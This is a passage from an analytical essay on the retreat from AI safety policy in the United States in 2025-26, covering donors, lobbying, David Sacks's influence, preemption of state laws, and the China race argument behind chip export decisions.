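Officials did not mention effective altruism in the main decisions and statements of 2025, including Trump's January orders, Vance's Paris speech, Lutnick's statement on CAISI and the Action Plan, which suggests that hostility to the movement did not cause the turn. Hegseth named the movement when he punished Anthropic, but that was a year later, and the dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with a model rather than whether anyone should test it. The Burns case comes closest to AI safety policy, but the reported objection was to his former employer.

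Officials don't always give their real reasons, and the earlier attacks may have had some effect. Vance's warning in Paris about companies that ask for safety rules closely resembles what Cruz had written about Moskovitz's fellows seven months earlier. Hostility to the movement could have made that suspicion more common among Republicans, even if no executive order mentioned it.

Other governments turned away from AI safety without a quarrel with effective altruism. Bordelon reported in 2023 that researchers affiliated with the movement largely dominated Britain's work on advanced AI, but Kyle still dropped "safety" from the name of Britain's AI institute. In Paris, Macron argued for acceleration on the grounds of investment and European competitiveness. The possible reasons Whittlestone gives for the change between Bletchley and Paris, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*,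 include new governments, competing priorities and a stronger sense of competition, but not the movement's reputation.

The movement's own strategy may have done more than its enemies to turn governments away from AI safety. Leicht argues in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* that AI safety inherited effective altruism's decision to persuade elites instead of building public support. This worked in 2023, when leaders such as the British prime minister Rishi Sunak knew little about AI and wanted experts to explain it. By 2025 politicians thought they understood the subject and could easily look up which side an adviser had taken on SB 1047. Safety advocates then had few voters to call on in either Britain or the United States, so a government could drop their policies at little political risk, even if it had nothing against them.

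## Technology investors in the Trump campaign and the White House

By 2025, people who wanted less regulation of AI had good access to the president. Technology investors had helped pay for Trump's campaign, and several people from their industry worked in his White House.

Investors can influence a government by giving money, taking jobs in it, or persuading officials. In the decision model, a donor who might fund an official's opponents increases C, the downside of a safety rule. An investor who becomes an official brings his own view of every term in the formula. But these forms of influence change policy only if officials would otherwise have acted differently. If Trump would have revoked Biden's order anyway, the investors who backed him got what they wanted but caused it only to the extent that their money helped him win.

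### Money in the 2024 campaign

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on 5 July 2024, called bad government policy the biggest threat to "Little Tech", their name for start-ups. Eleven days later, they endorsed Trump on a podcast.

AI was one of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's three main complaints about Biden, along with taxes and cryptocurrency, according to Hetzner (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump*. Andreessen said the "final straw" was a proposed 25% tax on unrealized gains, meaning increases in the value of things people still own. Under such a tax, a start-up founder might owe cash on shares that are hard to sell. They also accused Biden's financial regulators of a "brutal assault" on cryptocurrency, in which their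 firm had invested heavily.

Andreessen said that Biden's executive order on AI would create "an OPEC of AI", a cartel of the few companies big enough to comply. He also said that White House officials had told him they could classify whole areas of mathematics, as the government had once classified nuclear physics. The order was much milder. It required reports on large computing clusters but did not limit who could own one. Andreessen was mostly afraid of what might come next, and if officials did say they could classify mathematics, he had some reason to be. By his own account, though, AI rules were not what finally led him to support Trump.

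Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $2.5 million to a pro-Trump super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate its spending with a candidate. Andreessen gave another $844,600, the legal maximum, to Trump's campaign and the Republican Party, according to federal filings reported in Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley's Andreessen, Horowitz Give Millions to Trump* (2024). These sums were modest for a presidential election. Isaac Perlmutter, a former chairman of Marvel Entertainment, and his wife had given the same super PAC $25 million in 2024, according to BNN Bloomberg (2024). Sacks hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that brought in $12 million, more than the two investors gave, Fortune (2024) reported.

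Elon Musk gave far more than any of these investors. Wright and Leeds-Matthews, in *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*, found that about $250 million went to America PAC, the main super PAC he had formed to support Trump. That is more than forty times what Andreessen and Horowitz are known to have given to Trump's side. Musk had also backed SB 1047, which was much stricter than Biden's reporting rules. If Trump had set AI policy according to how much each donor spent, he would have kept those rules. But Musk had many other interests in Washington, and nothing suggests that he used his access in 2025 to defend AI safety.

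AI companies gave to Trump's inauguration after he had won. Meta, Amazon and Nvidia each gave $1 million, as did OpenAI's Sam Altman personally. Together they supplied less than 2% of the $239 million total, and the largest donor was a poultry company. Schouten, Wright and Leeds Matthews, in *Donald Trump raised nearly $240 million for his inauguration*, described the total as more than double the previous record. Max Stier, who runs a nonpartisan good-government group, called such gifts a way to "curry favor" with a new president. The gifts may have bought some goodwill, but Trump had promised more than a year earlier to cancel Biden's order, and Nvidia still faced new limits on its sales to China that spring.

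### Lobbying and super PACs after the election

The companies also spent more on lobbying. Eight large technology firms spent $71 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, according to Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Issue One is an advocacy group that wants tighter rules on money in politics and on technology companies. Meta spent a record $26.3 million, and Nvidia spent $4.95 million, up from $640,000 the year before.

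Those totals cover everything the companies lobbied about, including child safety and the ownership of TikTok. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) put lobbyists' earnings from AI-related work alone at almost $130 million in 2025, also a record. Even this figure includes lobbying by companies that wanted more regulation. OpenAI's spending rose by nearly 70% to just under $3 million, while Anthropic's rose by more than 330% to $3.1 million (Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*).

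The direction of causation is also unclear. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI in 2025, more than a quarter of all federal lobbyists. The number was flat from 2020 to 2022 and rose sharply in 2023, the year Biden signed his order and Congress began to consider AI laws. So companies seem to have hired lobbyists partly because they expected regulation. Those lobbyists may then have helped prevent it, but spending totals can't establish whether they did.

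In August 2025 investors and executives started a super PAC network called Leading the Future. It planned to spend $100 million supporting "AI-friendly" candidates of both parties, and its position on regulation matched Sacks's, according to Fortune (2025). The network followed the model of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. Such a group raises a large fund, rewards its allies and punishes a few opponents. Other legislators may then change their votes to avoid becoming the next target, so the group can influence far more legislators than it spends money on.

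Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that four people gave all but about $500,000 of the $75.5 million that Leading the Future's main committee had raised by the end of March 2026. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million between them. The Brockmans also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC. Before these donations, Greg Brockman's largest federal donation had been $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

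| When | Donor | Amount | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Elon Musk | More than $290 million | Mostly a pro-Trump super PAC |
| 2024 | Andreessen and Horowitz | $5.8 million | Pro-Trump super PAC, Trump's campaign and party |
| Around January 2025 | Meta, Amazon, Nvidia and Altman | $4 million | Trump's inauguration |
| Autumn 2025 | Greg and Anna Brockman | $25 million | MAGA Inc. |
| August 2025 to March 2026 | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | $75 million | Leading the Future |
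| Early 2026 | Anthropic | $20 million | Public First Action |

Apart from Musk's spending, which had little to do with AI rules, most of this money came after the main decisions in the 2025 turn away from AI safety. Leading the Future did not exist when Trump revoked Biden's order or when Lutnick renamed the testing institute. It may later have made Congress more cautious about AI laws.

The last row shows that money from the industry went to opposing sides. Public First Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards, works with three super PACs. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had given one of these super PACs more than $2 million. Some OpenAI staff may therefore have been paying to oppose a network that their company's president was funding. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence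 Operation* (2026) put the industry's gifts to such groups before the 2026 midterm elections at over $180 million. That figure includes Anthropic's money, so it is not a measure of spending against regulation.

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Bores lost the Democratic primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

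After that the networks became more careful. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated a week before the November election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent on races they could have changed had supported losing candidates. Such groups depend on legislators fearing them, so legislators may now be more willing to defy them.

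### Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios

Investors gained more direct influence through government jobs. Sacks was PayPal's chief operating officer in its early days and later founded the investment firm Craft Ventures. He co-hosts *All-In*, a popular podcast about technology and politics, on which Trump appeared during the campaign. Trump made him adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024. *Trump's Selection of an "AI Czar" Raises Concerns About Conflicts of Interest* (2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that nobody yet knew how much power the new post would have.

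Sacks stood beside Trump on 23 January 2025 as Trump signed the order calling for an AI action plan. The Information reported that Trump asked him whether it would put the country at the forefront, and that Sacks answered "Absolutely" and added, "We got to win."

*Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Sacks then produced the plan with Sriram Krishnan, a White House policy adviser who had been an investor at Andreessen Horowitz. So a former colleague of two large donors helped write the policy they cared about. Michael Kratsios, who signed the introduction with Sacks, ran the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He had worked for the investor Peter Thiel before joining Trump's first administration, where he became chief technology officer. Between the two administrations he was an executive at Scale AI, which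 supplies data for training and testing models.

The investors' power lay mainly in drafting and advice. CAISI belonged to Lutnick's department, and only Congress could pass a law. This may help explain why the testing center survived under an administration whose leading AI adviser mocked "doomers". People from the industry might also want to keep it for commercial reasons, since a company that sells testing has no reason to want testing to disappear. In February 2025 Scale AI announced that it would evaluate models in partnership with the American institute. The AI Now Institute cites this as a sign that companies were helping to set the standards by which governments would judge them. There is no evidence that Kratsios intervened on the center's behalf.

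The launch of the Action Plan showed how close the government and the industry had become. *All-In* and the Hill and Valley Forum, a group of legislators and technology investors, hosted the event in Washington as a live podcast called "Winning the AI Race". Sacks sat on stage with his co-hosts, one of whom said AI was "not destroying jobs". The guests included Vance, Kratsios and the heads of Nvidia and AMD, which make the chips AI companies need. Lisa Su of AMD called the plan "an excellent blueprint". A day later Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, described the event as a "victory lap" for accelerationists. She argued that their outlook had almost entirely displaced both the fairness experts and the catastrophic-risk researchers who had worked with Biden.

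### Sacks's investments

In November 2025 *The New York Times* reported that Sacks still had 708 technology investments, 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He was a "special government employee", an unpaid status that let him keep some private business interests. His filings did not show how much his remaining stakes were worth or when he had sold the others, so outsiders could not work out whether he had profited from the job.

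TheWrap's *David Sacks Calls NYT Conflict-of-Interest 'Hit Piece' a 'Willful Misunderstanding'* describes the four-page letter Sacks's lawyers sent the newspaper in response. They argued that Congress had created his status so that the government could use private experts, and accused the reporters of moving to a new allegation each time Sacks disproved one. The newspaper had removed a reference to a dinner with Nvidia's chief executive that never took place. On his podcast, Sacks said he had sold stakes worth hundreds of millions of dollars "at a substantial cost to my net worth", and that the Office of Government Ethics had found no conflict in his remaining holdings.

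Sacks received waivers that let him work on policies affecting his investments. Kathleen Clark, an expert on government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called them "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a pardon granted in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, thought the conflict of interest was worth tolerating. She doubted that Sacks, worth an estimated $2 billion, had gone to Washington to make money. She conceded that he and his friends would benefit from good AI policy, but preferred that to letting people who don't understand AI set the policy. Sacks told her that think-tank experts lack "a feel for how the technology industry really works". This argument supports involving people like Sacks in policymaking,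 but it is weaker support for letting one of them lead it while he keeps hundreds of related investments.

Sacks's investments may have mattered more for some policies than for others. Very few start-ups could afford to train a model large enough for Biden's reporting rules to apply, so Craft Ventures had little to gain directly from their repeal. Sacks had a clearer financial interest in blocking state laws such as Colorado's law on discrimination, which covers businesses that use AI as well as those that develop it, and so might affect many small companies. None of this shows that he acted for the money, since he could easily have held the same opinions without the investments. Steve Bannon, who campaigned against Sacks's policies, told NPR that the conflicts of interest mattered less to him than Sacks's judgment.

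### What the companies asked for

In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that regulating AI was "essential". Fifteen months later OpenAI opposed SB 1047. The AI Now Institute treats this as proof that the companies' earlier concern was superficial. It is similarly critical of Anthropic, which first opposed the bill and then, after amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that Anthropic was not certain of this.

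This record is suspicious, but it can be read more charitably. Altman had asked for federal regulation, and OpenAI said in 2024 that Congress, not California, should deal with the dangers of frontier models. A company can ask for a national law because it sincerely prefers one law to fifty different ones, or because it knows that Congress rarely passes any. The best test is what the company does when a federal rule becomes a real possibility, and in 2025 OpenAI was asking mainly for protection from state rules.

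The companies had begun to resist actual rules by August 2024, when Biden was still president and they could not know who would replace him, so they weren't simply following Trump.

In March 2025, companies sent the White House proposals for the Action Plan. The table compares some of the main requests from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with what the White House adopted in July.

| Request | Who made it | In the Action Plan? |
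|---|---|---|
| Relief from state AI laws | OpenAI, Google | Partly, through conditions on federal money |
| Freedom to train models on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google | No |
| Faster permits and more power for data centers | All three | Yes |
| More use of AI by the government | All three | Yes |
| Government tests for threats to national security | Anthropic most strongly | Yes, if developers agree |
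| Stricter enforcement of limits on chip exports | Anthropic | Yes |

Companies may have asked for a policy in the plan without being the reason it was included. Biden had also wanted faster permits, tests for national security and limits on chip exports, so the rows on those policies are poor evidence that companies changed anyone's mind. The first two rows are more useful, because OpenAI and Google wanted things that Biden had not offered. They got part of one request and nothing on the other, although Trump said in his speech at the launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article they learn from.

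Anthropic also got much of what it asked for, although Sacks accused it of fearmongering three months later. The White House seems to have accepted proposals from almost any company if they fit its goals of winning the AI race and protecting national security. All the companies had learned to describe their requests in those terms, and the argument about China was especially popular.

### Blocking state laws

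State laws are the best case for studying the industry's influence, because the White House and many companies disagreed with much of Trump's own party about them.

In spring 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to Trump's tax and spending bill. Under the Senate version, states that regulated AI would lose access to $500 million in federal money for broadband and AI infrastructure. Observers widely saw the measure as a victory for AI companies, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*.

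Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, along with many state legislators and attorneys general from both parties. In a national poll that Eichen and colleagues ran in April 2025, 58% of Americans and 54% of Republicans supported strict government regulation of AI.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. This count exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had wanted the moratorium voted to remove it once they knew it would fail. They included Ted Cruz, who had led the effort in the Senate. Still, supporters could not hold a majority together for a policy the industry badly wanted, even though Republicans controlled Congress.

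Technology companies had lobbied heavily during the fight. Minkin, writing for Issue One, found that eight large ones spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025. But they spent about $35 million in the second half, so spending did not surge unusually around the moratorium. The outcome of the fight suggests lobbyists have more trouble when an issue becomes public. A governor who says Washington is taking away his state's power to protect children can be more persuasive to a senator than a company that complains about fifty sets of rules.

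Three weeks after the Senate vote, Trump called for a single federal standard at the launch of the Action Plan. Republican leaders tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time in the annual defense bill, but failed. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order to pursue the same goal without Congress.

A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so Trump used indirect methods. His order, published in the Federal Register, gave the attorney general 30 days to create a task force solely to sue states over their AI laws. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws. States with laws on the list would lose access to some of the remaining money in a large federal broadband program, and agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to other grants. Trump also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would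 override conflicting state laws.

State AI laws remain in force under this order unless a court blocks them, Congress overrides them or a state gives in, so Issue One overstates its effect in saying that it "imposed a moratorium" on AI regulation. But a legislature short of money may give in, and a start-up's lawyers may advise it to wait and see which laws survive. The order could therefore discourage regulation even if the federal government never won a case.

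The order required the list of "onerous" laws to include any that might force developers to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution, which could help companies challenge laws much like Biden's reporting rules. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a law that would override conflicting state rules but exempt those on child safety, data centers and states' own use of AI. He did not exempt laws on catastrophic risk, though he left room for more exceptions later.

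This order shows Sacks's influence. Each of its six operative sections gives his office a role, either advising other officials or, with Kratsios, writing the proposed law. OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for the measure for months, according to Michigan Public, and the White House had shelved it the first few times Sacks proposed it. Andreessen had argued on X that "a 50-state patchwork is a startup killer", and Trump made the same argument in the order.

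Not every AI company wanted to eliminate state laws, since Anthropic had backed California's law on frontier models. As with SB 1047, the companies disagreed about the specific measure but agreed that a good federal law would be better than many state laws.

### Whether donors changed Trump's position

When Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump, he already agreed with them about Biden's AI order. He had promised to cancel it in December 2023, seven months before the endorsement, and Andreessen said that Trump's position on AI was one of the reasons for endorsing him.

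Trump's first term also suggests that his dislike of regulation did not come from Silicon Valley investors. In 2020 his budget office told agencies to avoid rules that would needlessly hold back AI, and Kratsios was one of the officials in charge of that policy. Private conversations with investors before December 2023 might have influenced Trump, but there is no good evidence of any, and the Trump fundraiser that BNN Bloomberg reports Andreessen attending was later, in June 2024.

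The case that technology investors influenced Trump is much stronger on preemption. Trump had not promised it in Iowa, nor was it in the party's platform. Republican governors opposed it, most Republican voters wanted strict regulation, and Congress had refused to pass it. Trump therefore had good party reasons to leave the subject alone. Instead, he took it up repeatedly after appointing an investor who wanted it, while some of the industry's richest people were giving large sums to his allies.

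Others also pushed for the order. Cruz had his own objections to state laws, and the belief that America was in a race made any obstacle look worse. The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. only a few months before the order, but Trump had already called for a single standard in July. It is therefore more likely that Sacks's persistence mattered than that the donation bought the order.

If Trump had chosen another adviser, he would probably still have revoked Biden's order but might have left state AI laws alone. Choosing Sacks also affected how the White House would judge new evidence about AI's dangers, because much of the job of assessing it fell to someone who would soon announce that the doomers had been wrong.

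## Rivalry with China as cause or justification

A senator who cares little about start-ups may still oppose AI regulation if he thinks it helps China. Companies, donors and officials all made that argument in 2025, and it reached people who had never heard of effective altruism. It is hard to tell from speeches who believed it, because officials who have always disliked regulation can say the same things as those who fear losing a race. Their other decisions are better evidence, especially those about what American companies may sell to China.

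### The case for racing

The strongest form of the argument is that the first country to build very advanced AI could keep its lead for good. AI that matched the best scientists and engineers could design weapons, break into an enemy's networks and help build the next generation of AI, so a lead of a few months might grow. China is close behind and will not stop just because the United States does. A safety rule that slows American developers could therefore give a dictatorship lasting military and economic power. The rule might not even prevent the danger, since Chinese developers could build the same systems with less care.

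People who are very worried about AI can accept all of this. If they think someone will build a dangerous system anyway, they may prefer that a democracy build it, with enough of a lead to take its time.

The argument can outweigh the benefits of almost any safety policy. In the earlier example, compulsory tests were worth $1 billion more than they cost. If losing the race would cost the United States $10 trillion (another invented number), the tests would stop being worthwhile if they raised the chance of losing by more than 1 in 10,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so nobody can disprove an opponent's claim that a rule might make the country lose the race. But the same arithmetic applies to everything else that might help China.

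The White House described the stakes more mildly in its Action Plan. It compared the contest to the space race and wrote that whoever has "the largest AI ecosystem" will set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". Those benefits are large, but a country that comes second in a contest over markets and standards can try again. Sacks called losing the race "unthinkable", which is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody was about to build a runaway superintelligence.

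### The call for a Manhattan Project

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on how trade with China affects national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published two weeks after Trump's election, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Under the proposal, Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the Pentagon would give the project's supplies its top priority rating so that manufacturers would fill those orders first.

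All 12 commissioners approved the report. Its information runs to 11 October, so they had finished most of it before the election. Enthusiasm for a race was therefore growing among China specialists from both parties while Biden was still president. The commissioners also wanted stronger controls on exports to China, which is consistent with a sincere fear of losing.

In Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), an interviewer asked about the danger of losing control of AGI. Michael Kuiken, one of the commissioners, answered, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week," though he conceded that there were "definitely risks along the way". His answer is about who should own AGI, and it doesn't help if nobody can control it. Randall Schriver, another commissioner, was not worried by the retreat from regulation, and said he would worry more if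 the country were "asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". Neither man disputed the risk, but both gave it less weight than the risk of coming second to China.

The White House did not adopt the idea in the Action Plan, which relied on private companies.

### What companies asked for in China's name

More than 8,700 people and organizations sent the White House ideas for the Action Plan, according to TechTarget. Nearly all of the largest AI companies mentioned competition with China, but they drew very different conclusions from it.

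In its submission of 13 March, OpenAI (2025) listed four of China's strategic advantages. Two came from the Chinese state's power to marshal resources and its overseas infrastructure program. The other two came from AI laws in American states and Western copyright law, both of which OpenAI wanted to change anyway. It proposed exempting companies in a voluntary federal testing program from state rules on "frontier model security". Its example of such rules was SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed. On copyright, it warned that if only Chinese developers could train on everything, "the race for AI is effectively over".

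At the launch of the Action Plan, Trump complained about copyright payments and argued that "China's not doing it", according to Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*.

Andreessen and Horowitz's firm feared "surrendering America's leadership position to other countries, particularly China". *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) explained that the firm wanted governments to punish harmful uses of AI under existing laws and leave the development of models alone. That approach is reasonable for fraud but poor for engineered pathogens, because a prosecution after the attack comes too late.

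Anthropic (2025) cited the same rivalry and asked for more government involvement. It wanted to preserve the AI Safety Institute and test "any powerful AI system, foreign or domestic", and it thought such tests should become compulsory if the evidence of danger justified them. It also wanted to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within American export limits. Nvidia's more powerful chips were better for the first stage of training, but the H20 was very good at generating text, which developers do in huge quantities when they train models to reason. Both companies used DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model that anyone could download from January 2025, to support their case. OpenAI took it as proof that America's lead was narrowing, while Anthropic reported that the model answered most questions about making biological weapons.

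The companies also disagreed about Biden's chip export rule. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, found that OpenAI and Microsoft wanted more countries to be able to buy chips freely, Anthropic wanted tighter limits on countries in the middle tier, and Google complained about the burden on American cloud companies. These positions tend to match each company's business. Microsoft and Google sell computing power around the world, while Anthropic does not sell chips and its proposals would leave its Chinese competitors with fewer of them. OpenAI also asked for strict chip controls on China, so its concern about the rivalry was not just an excuse, but fear of China does not determine what someone thinks about safety rules.

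### Whether the rules were slowing American developers

In the Action Plan, the White House complained that Biden's order "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", an objection to what might have come next. It did not say that the order had delayed any model. The plan also sensibly proposed asking businesses which federal regulations hinder AI, but Trump had revoked the order six months earlier.

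The introduction to *The State of American AI Policy*, a podcast by the investors Casado, Midha and Torenberg (2025), refers to "executive orders that chilled innovation" but doesn't measure the effect. The prospect of future rules may well have deterred founders, and such an effect would be hard to detect.

The direct burden was small, since developers only had to report to the government. If the reporting took 20 full-time employees at $500,000 each, it would cost $10 million a year, about a thousandth of the annual revenue that OpenAI claimed in mid-2025. Kraus also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15%. American developers do not seem to have struggled under the order, but it lasted less than 15 months, so any slow damage might not have appeared.

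State laws are a somewhat better example of rules that could slow companies down. OpenAI counted 781 state bills on AI in early 2025, and Sacks said at Davos in January 2026 that the country could lose the race with "1,200 different AI laws in the states" (Bove). However, most bills never become law, and most AI laws have little to do with training frontier models. Conflicting rules are hardest on small companies with few lawyers, which are not usually the ones closest to AGI.

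Revoking Biden's reporting rules may even have hurt the United States in the race with China, because the rules required companies to report how they protected their models' weights. Anthropic warned that the theft of a single frontier model could seriously damage the whole system of export controls, because a rival would get a model trained on chips it could not buy. A government determined to stay ahead of China would want to know how well American companies guard their models.

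### China's own rules

China was regulating AI too, in some ways more strictly than the United States. Its Interim Measures for Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023, two months before Biden signed his order. Companies whose public services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. A technical standard issued in 2024 calls for at least 2,000 test questions and a pass rate of 90%. The Chinese technology company Baidu presented its chatbot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators approved it. American developers have not needed similar approval to launch a chatbot.

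The measures also require developers to respect intellectual property in their training data. Chinese officials may do little to enforce this, but Trump was wrong if he meant that China had no such rule.

Most Chinese AI regulation is about political control. Companies must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their models from producing content that threatens the state. The rules exempt research that companies do not offer to the public, so a developer can train a dangerous model without triggering them. They are therefore a poor substitute for the tests that safety researchers want, and they probably slow product releases more than progress on frontier models.

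Still, China caught up considerably while requiring approval before release, which weakens the argument that a much lighter American rule would make the United States lose the race.

### Selling chips to China

A government that puts the race with China first should be willing to hurt its own companies to keep its lead. Chip exports are a good test, because China's shortage of computing power was its clearest disadvantage. The White House called denying adversaries advanced computing power "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security" in the Action Plan, and proposed new export controls on parts for chipmaking machines. But its decisions on chip sales were much less consistent.

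| Date | Decision | Main terms | China's access |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Halt H20 sales | Sales stop | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Allow H20 sales again | Nvidia and AMD later agree to give the government 15% of their revenue from China | Looser |
| 8 December 2025 | Announce H200 sales | The government takes 25%; newer chips excluded | Looser |
| 15 January 2026 | Change the rule on H200 licenses | Case-by-case review, with a cap on volume | Looser |
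| November 2026 | Restrict use of American chips in overseas data centers | Aimed at Chinese companies | Tighter |

In April 2025 the administration passed the test by doing what Anthropic had asked and blocking a product that Nvidia had built for the Chinese market. It reversed itself three months later, in the same month as the Action Plan, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. That summer Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to share 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to Torre News' *Trump greenlights Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2025).

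Allowing H200 sales to China was a bigger concession. The chip was from Nvidia's second-best line of processors (Reuters, *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, 2025) and about 18 months behind the company's best (NDTV, *Trump Says US Will Allow Sale of Nvidia H200 AI Chips*). Trump said he would "protect National Security, create American Jobs, and keep America's lead in AI" (The Express Tribune, 2025). In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security switched from presuming it would refuse licenses to reviewing applications case by case (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026).

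The sales came with substantial conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers to prevent unauthorized remote use, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* (2026). An independent American laboratory also had to test the chips before export, so the administration was willing to require outside testing before a sale, at least for hardware. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) describes how the government would collect its 25% through an import duty.

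The administration argued that the sales would keep China dependent on American technology. Chinese engineers who use Nvidia's chips write software for them, which makes switching expensive. The sales also take customers from Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and earn Nvidia money for research. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security). Officials presented the policy as a compromise between selling everything and selling nothing.

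This theory is coherent, and someone who sincerely wanted to win could believe it, but it concerns the race between chipmakers. Selling chips may help Nvidia beat Huawei while also helping Chinese developers catch up with OpenAI. If advanced AI really gives its first owner lasting power, the race between AI developers matters far more. The government's share of the revenue is also hard to explain as security policy. A 25% payment does not make dangerous sales safe, and the government should not tax the sales if they strengthen the country's lead.

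The plan also needed China's cooperation. Beijing was already telling companies to avoid American technology when Trump announced the sales, and by January Sacks was saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 and outwitting American strategy (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Even counting the whole $2.4 billion as a gain to the United States, the sales would be a net loss if they raised the chance of losing the hypothetical $10 trillion race by more than about 1 in 4,200.

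Other motives fit the record better. Trump announced the H200 decision after a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months for easier sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster. Trade diplomacy and Nvidia's revenue seem to have outweighed the race with China, even though officials had used that race to dismiss safety rules that cost far less.

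Administration officials were divided over chip sales, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). In November 2026, days before Trump was due to visit China, the administration tightened controls on Chinese companies' access to American chips through data centers in other countries. That same week the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). So some officials probably did put the race with China first, but they did not always decide policy.

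### Is there a race?

Some scholars think the AI race with China exists largely in Washington's rhetoric. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was racing to build superintelligence. He and Stephen Cave had warned in 2018 that talk of a race could be dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it would encourage developers to cut corners and make governments less willing to cooperate.

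The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that past industrial revolutions favored the countries that spread a new technology throughout their economies, which were not always the ones that invented it. If AI is similar, a few weeks' delay at the frontier matters little. The White House accepted part of this argument in the Action Plan, saying that slow adoption was holding AI back more than a lack of models. It named distrust of the technology and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards" among the causes. That is close to Sullivan's argument that safety standards can help a country compete.

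Others believe the race is real. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. But he also wanted a comfortable American lead so that developers would have time to make their systems safe. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), took the rivalry as seriously and opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI because China might sabotage it.

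Since 2017, China's official goal has been to lead the world in AI by 2030, so Washington did not invent the competition. The evidence that China is racing to build AGI is much weaker, and only such a race would justify treating every delay as a disaster. Even people who believe China is racing disagree about whether to respond with fewer safeguards.

### Rivalry before the turn

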